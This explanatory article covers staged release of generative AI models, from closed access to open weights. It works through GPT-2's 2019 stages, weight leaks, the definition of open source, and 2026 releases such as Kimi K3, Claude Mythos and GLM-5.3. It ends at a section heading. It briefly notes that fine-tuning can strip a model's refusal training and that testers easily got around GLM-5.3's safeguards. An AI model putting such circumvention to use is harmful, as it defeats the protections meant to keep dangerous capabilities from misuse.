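# Staged release of generative AI models, from closed access to open weights

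## What a release can include, and the steps from closed to open

Staged release means widening access to a trained AI model in steps, with time between them to look for harm and prepare defences. Developers of generative AI models, which produce text, images, computer code or other content, can also keep a model private, let people use it through a website, rent it to other software companies, or put its files online for anyone to download. The choice became a public controversy in 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, and people still disagree about where a release should stop. Some would widen access as evidence of safety comes in, some would keep the most capable models on the developer's own servers, and some would publish the files.

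*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges these options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Irene Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, and she based the scale on releases from 2018 to 2022.

### Weights, and the other parts of a model

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. A language model's weights start out more or less random. The training software feeds in a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines AI weights as the learned parameters that overlay a model's architecture to produce an output from an input. The architecture specifies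 which numbers to multiply and in what order. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and a program to run them has a working model.

Weights are expensive to produce, but anyone who has the file can copy it for the price of the bandwidth. Kimi K3, a language model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the full download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That fits on an ordinary external hard drive, though running the model takes far more hardware than storing it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, reported that a much smaller model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end processors and cost roughly $2.75 million. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety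 Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

The weights are also the part that lets someone change a model. In fine-tuning, a developer or user trains the finished weights further on a smaller set of examples. Bengio and colleagues mention fine-tuning for legal drafting, medical note-taking and minority languages that the original training served badly. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

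Solaiman divides the material that can accompany a model into what helps outsiders judge its risks and what helps them reproduce it. The material on risk includes the training data, an account of how the developer collected it, information about the people who rated the model's answers, and any evaluation results. The material for reproducing the model includes the technical paper, the training code, the configuration settings and the measurements that the developer logged during training. Training data belongs in both groups, because an auditor can search it for bias and nobody can reproduce the same model without it. Developers tend to withhold data because of privacy, consent or intellectual property, and code because of competition or fear of misuse.

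Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), shows how much a release can include. Ettinger and colleagues published the final weights and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They also published the exact mix of text the model learned from and the pool of cleaned source text behind it, which contains 9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The release also includes the training logs and the code for training, data cleaning and evaluation. Most developers who let people download a model publish little besides the weights.

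### Why a published copy cannot come back

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the power to withdraw them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, that open-weight models "come with no undo button". Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also roll out a fix to every user at once, while someone with a downloaded copy can ignore it.

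On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals from using two of its hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a successor model. If the weights had been on the internet, the directive would have had little effect on anyone who already had a copy.

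The same control also lets a company retire models, a routine use that customers notice more often. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page for developers, the company announced in May 2026 that it would shut down two model versions on 10 August. A business that runs downloaded weights on its own machines does not have to plan around such dates.

### The six levels

At the closed end of Solaiman's gradient, nobody outside the developer can use the model, and outsiders may not know it exists. Her two examples, Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher, were publicly announced, though. Outsiders could see sample outputs, but the developers had chosen them, and Solaiman warns that such a selection gives little insight into a system's capabilities or biases.

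The next step is gradual or staged release, in which what outsiders can do with the model depends on the current stage. The developer controls the timing as long as nothing leaks. Stability AI launched a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022 and planned to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days after the launch. Solaiman found no standard length for a stage. She estimates that serious research on social effects takes at least several weeks, often months, and sometimes years.

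Hosted access, in Solaiman's narrow sense, means that people use the model through a website or an app. Users of Midjourney, another image generator, type a description into a chat window or web page and receive a picture. They can do only what the interface offers. The provider can log, filter or refuse any request, and can close the user's account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic recently found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this partly because the model ran on a system that the company oversees.

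An API, or application programming interface, lets other software use a hosted model. A programmer can send it thousands of requests, build a product on it or test it systematically, which makes research easier than through a chat window. OpenAI first released GPT-3 this way, for queries only. The model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider keeps all the controls it has with a website and can also cap the number of requests. Both forms of access are commonly called "hosted". Outsiders can still learn some things about the model that the provider hasn't disclosed. For example, outside researchers used a testing tool from the open research collective EleutherAI to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI was serving.

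Some APIs also allow fine-tuning. The customer supplies the examples, and the provider does the training and keeps the resulting weights. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate level and give OpenAI's GPT-5 as the example. The provider can end this service when it chooses, and OpenAI is now winding its own down. According to a notice that a customer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can run new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and nobody can after that. Models that customers have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

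With downloadable access, an outsider can run the model offline and in private, inspect its internals, fine-tune it and switch off its content filters. Solaiman's example is OPT-175B, which Meta released in 2022. The developer still decides what else to publish and can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but the licence is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited this.

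A fully open release also includes the data, the code and the documentation. Outsiders can then check what the model learned from, retrain it with changes, or build a successor. The developer's only remaining control is the licence. EleutherAI released its models GPT-J and GPT-Neo together with the Pile, a text collection it had assembled for training. BigScience, a community of over 1,000 researchers, built the multilingual model BLOOM in the open from the start. Solaiman requires only basic documentation of each component for this level, so two "fully open" models can differ a good deal in how much an outsider could reconstruct.

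### Who gets in, and when

The gradient involves at least two choices, which Solaiman treats separately. One is infrastructure, meaning whether people use the model through a website, through an API or as a file they download. The other is gating, meaning that someone selects who gets access. A developer can open either a hosted model or a download to the public, or limit it to approved users. Only the fully open level excludes gating by definition.

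Anthropic's releases of late 2026 show that the choice of infrastructure is separate from the choice of who gets access. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same infrastructure and, according to Anthropic's Mythos product page, the same underlying model. The public can use Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted, mainly security teams and life scientists, who can apply for those advanced capabilities. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards take effect.

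Gating works much better for hosted models than for downloadable ones. A provider can revoke access to a hosted model, although users may share a password or a screen. A researcher who has received weights under an agreement can send them to a colleague, and the developer may never find out. Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloads, but sees some value in it because it makes the model harder to pass around.

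Timing is a further choice. The other five levels each describe what outsiders can do with a model at a given moment, whereas staged release describes how that access changes over time. Solaiman handles this difference by classifying each system according to its original release, so GPT-2 counts as staged although anyone can download it today.

Many models move along the gradient without anyone calling it staged release. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 went from hosted access to an API after seven months. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in early July 2026 through its own website, apps and paid API, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download* (2026) gave 27 July as the release date for the weights. Under Solaiman's definition, developers use the time between stages to reduce risk, by watching for malicious users and studying possible harms. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3*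 (2026), the page where the weights were to appear, showed a list of features and a countdown to a fixed date. A countdown does not depend on what anyone learns before it ends, so the sequence alone does not make K3 a staged release in the full sense.

The Mythos models come closer, because the next step depended on a condition, at least as the company described it. Anthropic gave the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, to a group of large technology companies and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could secure it. The company said then that broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, and in June it judged that it had, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

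### What Solaiman asks developers to weigh

Solaiman does not say which level is best. She names six considerations for whoever makes the decision:

- Concentration of power: if only a few rich companies can build and run these systems, they also decide how the systems behave and where the field goes.
- Unequal performance and social harm: a system that few kinds of people helped to develop is likelier to work badly for some groups and to reinforce existing biases.
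- Misuse: better output makes for better deepfakes and disinformation, and limiting access prevents some of this but not all.
- Auditability: outsiders can examine a system only as far as their access, their skills and the available tools allow.
- Accountability: when a system contributes to harm, it is unclear who should answer for it, and wider release makes harm likelier.
- Value judgements in gating: someone has to decide which content to block, and cultures and laws differ, for instance on sexual content.

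These considerations conflict. Opening a system up makes audits and outside research easier, but it also makes misuse harder to control. Restricting access to prevent misuse leaves whoever controls access with more of the power described in the first consideration.

Solaiman also plotted prominent releases from 2018 to 2022, and her findings describe only that period. Openness was the norm until GPT-2, after which developers of language models closed or limited access more often. Models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed near the open end, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Google and DeepMind accounted for most of the fully closed systems, and OpenAI chose intermediate levels of access more often than any other company. The open releases came mainly from smaller organisations founded to be open. Solaiman did not claim her sample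 was exhaustive, and she left out fine-tuned versions.

Size no longer predicts whether a model is closed. The open-weight model Kimi K3 has more than 400 times Solaiman's mark of six billion parameters. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the model ranked third among all models on Artificial Analysis's broad capability index when it launched. In August 2025 OpenAI published weights for the first time since GPT-2. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks.

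### Old cases beside new ones

The table sets Solaiman's original cases beside more recent models.

| Level | Solaiman's case | More recent case |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Gopher | Flamingo (the example in Bengio and colleagues) |
| Staged | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview, followed by the public Claude Fable 5 |
| Hosted or API | GPT-3 | Claude Mythos 5.2 (vetted users only); Claude Fable 5.2 (public) |
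| Downloadable | OPT-175B | Kimi K3 |
| Fully open | BLOOM | Olmo 3 |

The top row has the weakest examples because the public can name a closed model only if its developer has talked about it. A survey from 2026 still uses Flamingo, a Google DeepMind model from 2022 that is hardly newer than Gopher. In the hosted row, two releases with very different audiences share one cell because the gradient measures infrastructure better than who is allowed access.

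The bottom row is the easiest to match to a release, and Olmo 3 is not the only example. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully open model with 16 billion parameters, trained on AMD processors. Its developers released checkpoints from every major training stage, the data mixtures, the training code and the evaluation protocols. Models like these are far smaller than Kimi K3, so the most open models are not the most capable ones available to download.

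### Open weights and open source

A model has open weights if anyone may download its trained parameters, whether or not the developer has published the data and code. News reports often call any such model "open source", but most of them are only open weights. The Open Source AI Definition 1.0, published by the Open Source Initiative in 2024, sets a stricter standard for open source. Everyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. So that people can exercise these freedoms, the developer must provide the parameters, the complete source code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

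The definition lets a developer withhold training data that it cannot legally share, such as medical records, if it describes the data in detail. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected that for a neural network "the training data is the source code", so a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, suspected that companies wanting both secrecy and the open-source label had co-opted the Initiative. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that people do not necessarily need the original data to modify a trained model, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. This is a fair point about the freedom to modify a model, but a weaker one about the freedom to study it, for which the Initiative itself calls training data important.

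"Open source" in this sense therefore differs slightly from "fully open". A model trained partly on hospital records could meet the Open Source Initiative's definition without being fully open. Conversely, Solaiman counts BLOOM as fully open, but its licence forbids certain uses, and the Initiative says it would probably pass only with different terms. Volunteers who tried out the definition passed an earlier version of OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, and failed Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, though the Initiative does not consider these results certifications.

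Kimi K3 is open-weight rather than open source. Its licence requires any company that sells access to hosted models and has group revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. That conflicts with the freedom to use a system without asking permission. Moonshot also had not disclosed the training data at launch. CBS News nevertheless gives Kimi as an example of a model that can be both open-weight and open source, though Willison points out that Moonshot's own materials consistently say "open weight".

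## The case for releasing in stages

Nobody can predict everything people will do with a general-purpose model. A few dozen testers may work for months and still miss a use that is quickly found by one of millions of users with their own tools and motives. Supporters of staged release want developers to gather more evidence before they commit themselves. The developer lets a limited group use the model, or publishes a weaker version of it, watches what happens, and takes the next step only if the results are good enough. A developer who waits can still decide not to publish the weights, which cannot be recalled once they are out.

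Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model would bring 10 units of benefit if it is harmless and 60 units of loss if it is harmful, and that the developer puts the chance of harm at 10%. Releasing it at once then has an average net benefit of 3 units (9 minus 6). Suppose also that a trial stage would lower this average by 1 unit by delaying the benefits. If the trial always exposes a harmful model, and the developer then holds it back, the average rises to 8. If the trial exposes half of the harmful models, the average is 5. If it exposes none, or if the developer would release the model regardless of the results, the average drops to 2, which is worse than skipping the trial. With these numbers, a trial is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-six chance of stopping the release of a harmful model.

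A delay can also give other people time to prepare, even if the developer learns nothing new about the model. OpenAI hoped for both benefits when it released GPT-2 in stages. In OpenAI's account of the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote that the delay gave OpenAI time to study risks, researchers time to work on defences, and the public time to become more suspicious of what it reads.

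### GPT-2, February to November 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose in many styles. OpenAI had trained four versions, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It published the smallest and withheld the rest because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media.

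The best-known staged release began as a refusal to publish the full model. According to a retrospective from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI announced this decision in February and did not announce a release in stages until May, when it released the second version.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
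| February | 124 million | The research paper | No score reported |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a template for sharing agreements | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector for GPT-2 text | 6.91 |

OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 weights 264 days after announcing the model (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). It released a larger version at each stage. Larger versions tend to produce better text, so OpenAI expected to learn from the smaller ones what might go wrong with the larger ones.

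To study the versions it had not published, OpenAI relied on four outside partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software can detect text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. Partners signed a non-commercial agreement and received the model itself, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both. The November report contains results from Cornell and Middlebury but describes the Oregon and Texas projects as work in progress, so OpenAI took the last step of the release before those two partners had reported.

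### What the partners found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell gave GPT-2 the first paragraph or two of a real New York Times article, had it write the rest, and asked people whether the result was credible. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles. A person had picked the better samples, to imitate a propagandist who discards bad drafts. OpenAI wrote that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

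A follow-up study replaced the person who picked the outputs with a script that screened for obvious glitches, and it tested many more outputs, which is closer to how a spammer would work. The researchers combined readers' ratings of clarity, accuracy and believability into a credibility score. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away, and many gave a story's plausibility as their reason for trusting it.

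OpenAI treated the small final increase in the average score, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the largest model. This reasoning is partly sound, because the 774-million-parameter version was already public and OpenAI could withhold only the difference between the two. But the average doesn't show where the models differed. Kreps and McCain found that the largest model's advantage lay mainly in its best outputs, which are the only ones a propagandist who keeps one draft in twenty would use. Judging each stage only against the previous one also overlooks the cumulative increase, which was 0.84 points between May and November.

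To test for misuse directly, the Middlebury team assembled four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and fine-tuned GPT-2 on each. The output largely kept to the intended ideology, judging by its characteristic words and topics, which are a rough measure. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to identify. However, the detector almost never flagged human writing, so even a few flagged posts from one account would be good grounds for suspicion.

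OpenAI's own work on detection had mixed results. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs recognised unrestricted samples from the smallest model with 88% accuracy and samples from the largest with 74%, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI also fine-tuned another language model into a stronger detector, which reached about 95% on samples from the largest model. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more.

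A detector that is 95% accurate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose GPT-2 writes 1% of the posts on a website, and the detector misclassifies 5% of both machine and human posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 machine posts and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would correctly flag about 100 posts and wrongly flag about 10. OpenAI agreed that 95% was too low for a detector used alone, and wanted platforms to combine it with human judgement and with metadata, such as how fast an account posts.

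Solaiman and colleagues also found that small models don't reliably show what to expect from large ones. Detectors trained on a large model's text worked well on text from smaller models, but detectors trained on small models' text did worse on text from larger ones. Anyone who trained a detector using only the published versions of GPT-2 would therefore have been less prepared for the full model. OpenAI partly remedied this in May by publishing sample outputs from all four versions. Researchers could train detectors on the largest model's output six months before they could download the model, which suggests that some of the benefits of a release don't require the weights.

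### Looking for misuse and not finding it

OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It saw people discuss misusing GPT-2, mostly for spam and phishing, but found no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. They seemed to understand little of the technology, and by mid-May they were talking about it less. When OpenAI published the largest model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

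How much this proves depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice any misuse. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of misusing the model. If monitoring would catch that misuse 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 17%. If monitoring would catch it only 5% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to just under 49%.

Hobbyists who plan things on public forums are closer to the first case, and intelligence services to the second. Solaiman and colleagues drew the same distinction, concluding that less skilled people were a less immediate threat than they had thought, but acknowledging they could not rule out work by criminal groups or states. OpenAI did not have the resources to track state-backed hackers, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. A competent propagandist could also have used GPT-2 without anyone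 recognising the results, since the available detectors missed some of its text and flagged human writing as machine-generated.

OpenAI also had only about three months to observe how the public used the 774-million-parameter version. Solaiman and colleagues expected that using such models, for good or ill, would take less skill over time, and they worried that somebody would build an easy interface for mass-producing text. The low level of activity on forums in 2019 was not enough to predict what people would do once such an interface existed.

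### The critics of 2019

Machine-learning researchers and policy specialists reacted very differently to OpenAI's announcement, according to CSET. Many researchers accused the company of creating hype and of damaging the norm that scientists publish enough for others to check their work. Policy specialists mostly welcomed an attempt to set norms for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially dangerous.

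The complaint about hype is partly right. OpenAI had said it wanted to start a discussion about publication, so the attention was intended. The attention also had a drawback that the critics could not have known about. Solaiman and colleagues believed that the forum users who discussed misusing GPT-2 had become interested because of the media coverage. But OpenAI also published much that a company interested only in publicity could have withheld, including unflattering results about its detectors and examples of the model's biases.

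OpenAI's paper, smaller models, sample outputs and four partnerships were useful for open science, but researchers elsewhere who wanted to check claims about the full model had to wait until November or train a copy. The partnerships were also hard to extend because each one took long negotiation, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard agreement would suit everyone. They suggested vetting researchers once and giving them access to several models on the same terms, and warned that private sharing should not shut out researchers with little computing power.

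The third objection was that withholding the model was pointless because others could build it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some held back voluntarily. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his replication in defiance of OpenAI, but kept it private after talking to the company and other researchers. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted a similar staged approach for GROVER, their own news-writing model. But voluntary restraint works only if every capable group takes part, and in August two researchers at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that they could.

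This objection seems the strongest of the three, though it shows the limits of staging more than it refutes the case for it. The first public copy came about six months after the announcement, so OpenAI did gain some time, but by November it was gaining very little. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

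In August OpenAI said that a partner's results, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, might change its plans. By November it knew that the model could be fine-tuned to write propaganda, and that its best detector was less accurate than it had said was necessary. It took the last step anyway, judging these risks acceptable because it had seen many benign uses, such as writing aids and code completion, and no misuse. That may well have been the right decision. But OpenAI had not said beforehand how bad the results would have to be to stop the release, so an outsider cannot tell whether the evidence passed a test or whether the company would have found a reason to go ahead regardless. Solaiman and colleagues themselves found it difficult to weigh the harms and benefits before publication, and called for better frameworks.

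### When leaks cut a stage short

Staging also depends on the developer controlling when each stage ends. Stability AI lost that control in 2022, when the weights for Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days into the hosted stage. Anything the company might have learned after the leak came too late to affect the release.

Meta had a similar experience with LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. In February 2023 the company offered the weights to researchers, approving applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the files on the forum 4chan, which made the weights available to the public. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central copy to delete. That July, Meta offered the next generation, Llama 2, for general download.

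Solaiman and colleagues had described this weakness in 2019, warning that a hack or leak is more likely to release a model early when more partners hold it. If each of 500 recipients independently has a 0.2% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%, and one is enough to make the model public. Developers who want many people to test a model before publication therefore have good reason to keep it on their own servers and let testers use it there, as OpenAI did for partners who received only the secure interface.

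### From smaller models to fewer users

In 2019, "staged release" meant publishing the weights of a weaker model before those of a stronger one. Many leading models are now never made available for download, and the term usually refers to a hosted model that the developer opens to a few users first and to more users later. In the early stage, the developer may also withhold fine-tuning, limit the number of requests, or admit only users it can monitor closely. Anthropic used this newer form of staged release when it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview before releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public.

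The newer form of staged release fixes some of the problems with GPT-2's stages. Testers use the actual model, so the developer doesn't have to guess how it will behave from a smaller version. The developer can also read usage logs, while OpenAI had to search forums for signs of how people were using GPT-2. And the developer can reverse a stage, whereas OpenAI could not have withdrawn the 355-million-parameter version if problems had emerged in the summer of 2019.

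Some of the evidence from staged release is less reliable, however. A company that admits only vetted security firms will see little misuse because it has excluded the people most likely to attempt it. If it plans to publish the weights later, it also has to test the model with its safeguards removed, because people who download the model can run it without the provider's filters. A month with little misuse on the hosted service shows only that the model and its filters together are reasonably safe.

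Under the looser meaning of the term, almost any product with a trial period now counts as a staged release. A narrow first stage will reveal little new if the developer tests the model thoroughly before release and monitors hosted traffic well. It is more useful when the tests are patchy or the model is far ahead of anything already available. It is less useful for a small improvement on existing models, because public use of those models has in effect already shown most of what the stage would reveal.

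### Kimi K3's eleven days

The two most prominent Chinese open-weight releases of summer 2026 both had a hosted stage before the weights came out. Moonshot AI launched the hosted version of Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Willison noted that the weights followed on 27 July, the date the company had promised. That eleven-day gap is short compared with GPT-2's nine months, but many developers release the weights on the day they announce a model. Commey lists Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss as examples.

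In that time, the British and American government testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly examined K3's hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as not yet released. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, presents the results as fairly reassuring. If they had been alarming, Moonshot would have had a few days to reconsider the release.

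Whether it would have changed course is unclear. The countdown on Hugging Face was tied to a date, not a test result, and the page invited users to sign up for an email alert. Changing course would have disappointed people waiting for the release, which would have made it harder to weigh bad news impartially.

The model's size also means many people can't use it right away. Commey points out that Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 specialised processors to run K3, so a small hospital or a lone hacker who has the weights still can't do much with them. This barrier gets lower as hardware becomes cheaper and others make compressed versions, and Moonshot can't raise it again.

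### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, a language model aimed mainly at programming, and said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks for safety reasons. The model had become better at finding and exploiting security flaws than the company had expected. Z.ai wrote that such skills help defenders but also carry clear risks, in a statement quoted in *GLM-5.3* (2026) from Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models. Selected security partners would first test the model in controlled settings. Z.ai would then offer broader access and an API, and release the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations and preparations.

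Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai planned to give defenders access first, as Anthropic had with Mythos, but unlike Anthropic it had committed to a public release. It argued that open-source software developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few providers of closed models should not control those tools.

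Z.ai's own figures show why it was concerned. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in source code and prove that they are real. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test the next step, turning a flaw into a working attack.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Anthropic's model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (score) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (score) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
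| ExploitGym (tasks solved in 2 / 6 hours) | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 | 36 / 70 | 181 / 247 | 216 / 293 |

GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of the best American models at finding flaws but well behind them at exploiting flaws. Z.ai built it from the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and changed only the later training, yet its ExploitBench score more than doubled and it solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks in the shorter period. ExploitGym has 869 tasks, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, so the model solved about 12% of them in the shorter period and 15% in the longer one.

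According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai adjusted the time limits in the table for how fast each model produces text, so that slower models would not be at a disadvantage. The "hours" are therefore not clock hours. It is also uncertain which model the Anthropic column describes. The model card lists Fable 5, with a fallback, but Baptista and Chen give the same CyberGym and ExploitBench scores for Mythos 5, the version without cybersecurity safeguards. If the card is right, Anthropic's safeguards may have lowered some of the model's scores.

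### What the delay achieved

The delay lasted either 11 or 14 days, depending on the source. Noze reports that the weights came out on 25 August, three days ahead of schedule, while KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the date as 28 August.

Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service, not only selected partners, could use GLM-5.3 from the first day. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts the cheapest subscription at $18 a month. Z.ai restricted access to the weights during the controlled stage and said it would reserve the most sensitive security functions for verified users. For everyone else, it relied on filters for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks.

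Z.ai said it would use the time to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Two weeks was enough to complete at least basic assessments. Strengthening the safeguards was an odd goal for an open-weight release, because Z.ai would no longer control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. The company acknowledged this itself, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reports that outside testers found the safeguards easy to get around after the release.

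Repairing vulnerable software would have been a better use of the interval, since a patch protects people whatever happens to the model's safeguards. Z.ai had begun this work with Chinese security teams and found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. At the announcement, it had publicly disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the rest under embargo while it notified the projects. An attacker with the weights could look for the same flaws. It would have made sense to decide when to publish by how many serious flaws maintainers had fixed, but Z.ai set a period of about two weeks, which is very little time for volunteers to fix a difficult bug and get the fix to every user.

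Z.ai left unclear whether a finding could have stopped the release. It promised to publish the weights once the evaluations were complete, which could happen even if the model failed them, and it did not name a result that would make it withhold the weights. It also gave a rough date, so a longer delay would have looked like a broken promise. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would speed up cyberattacks considerably, and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. Z.ai published the weights roughly on schedule.

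Interconnects doubted that the delay mattered much, arguing that if Z.ai had held its model back, another developer would soon have published one with similar capabilities, so governments and industry should prepare all software for such models. This replication objection was also raised in 2019, and it is stronger now because more companies can train a leading model. A two-week delay would still be useful if maintainers repaired the worst flaws in that time, since the repairs would also help against every later model. Without those repairs, the delay would mostly just postpone the company's own release.

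### The most open option that the evidence supports

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, has tried to turn staged release into a general rule. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which it published two weeks before GLM-5.3's launch, commits the company to choosing, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports. Before publishing a model's weights, the company could offer a monitored API, fine-tuning on its own servers, and access for vetted defenders.

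Before it widens access, the company asks whether the model is safe, including after someone removes its guardrails. It also asks whether the "ecosystem" is ready, meaning whether organisations can patch their systems early, catch attacks in progress and use AI in their own defence. The second question makes the rule more flexible than a simple danger threshold. A model that is too risky to publish in March might be acceptable in September because defenders have caught up, so the company has a reason to revisit a decision to withhold it.

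Thinking Machines admits that although defenders learn by working with capable models, each expansion of access under this plan also reaches more people who might misuse them. The stages must also be short enough for the lessons to stay relevant. A nine-month schedule like GPT-2's would now span several generations of models, so defenders would finish preparing for a system that attackers had already replaced. Yet Solaiman estimated that serious research on social effects takes at least several weeks and often months, longer than either Chinese company waited. A developer will often be unable to keep pace with the field and also wait for the slower kinds of evidence.

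The rule improves on a countdown because it lets the company decide not to release the weights. But it does not settle the hardest question, how to judge whether the evidence supports release. "The evidence supports it" could mean that tests found no serious danger, or that they showed danger to be unlikely, and a cautious developer and an eager one could read the same results differently. The company's first open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, were not much of a test of the rule because neither was at the frontier. The company mainly had to judge whether they added material risk to what other open-weight models already posed, and it concluded that they probably did not. A model clearly ahead of every published one would be harder to judge, and the policy does not specify which test results would lead the company to keep its weights private.

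## The case for keeping the model hosted

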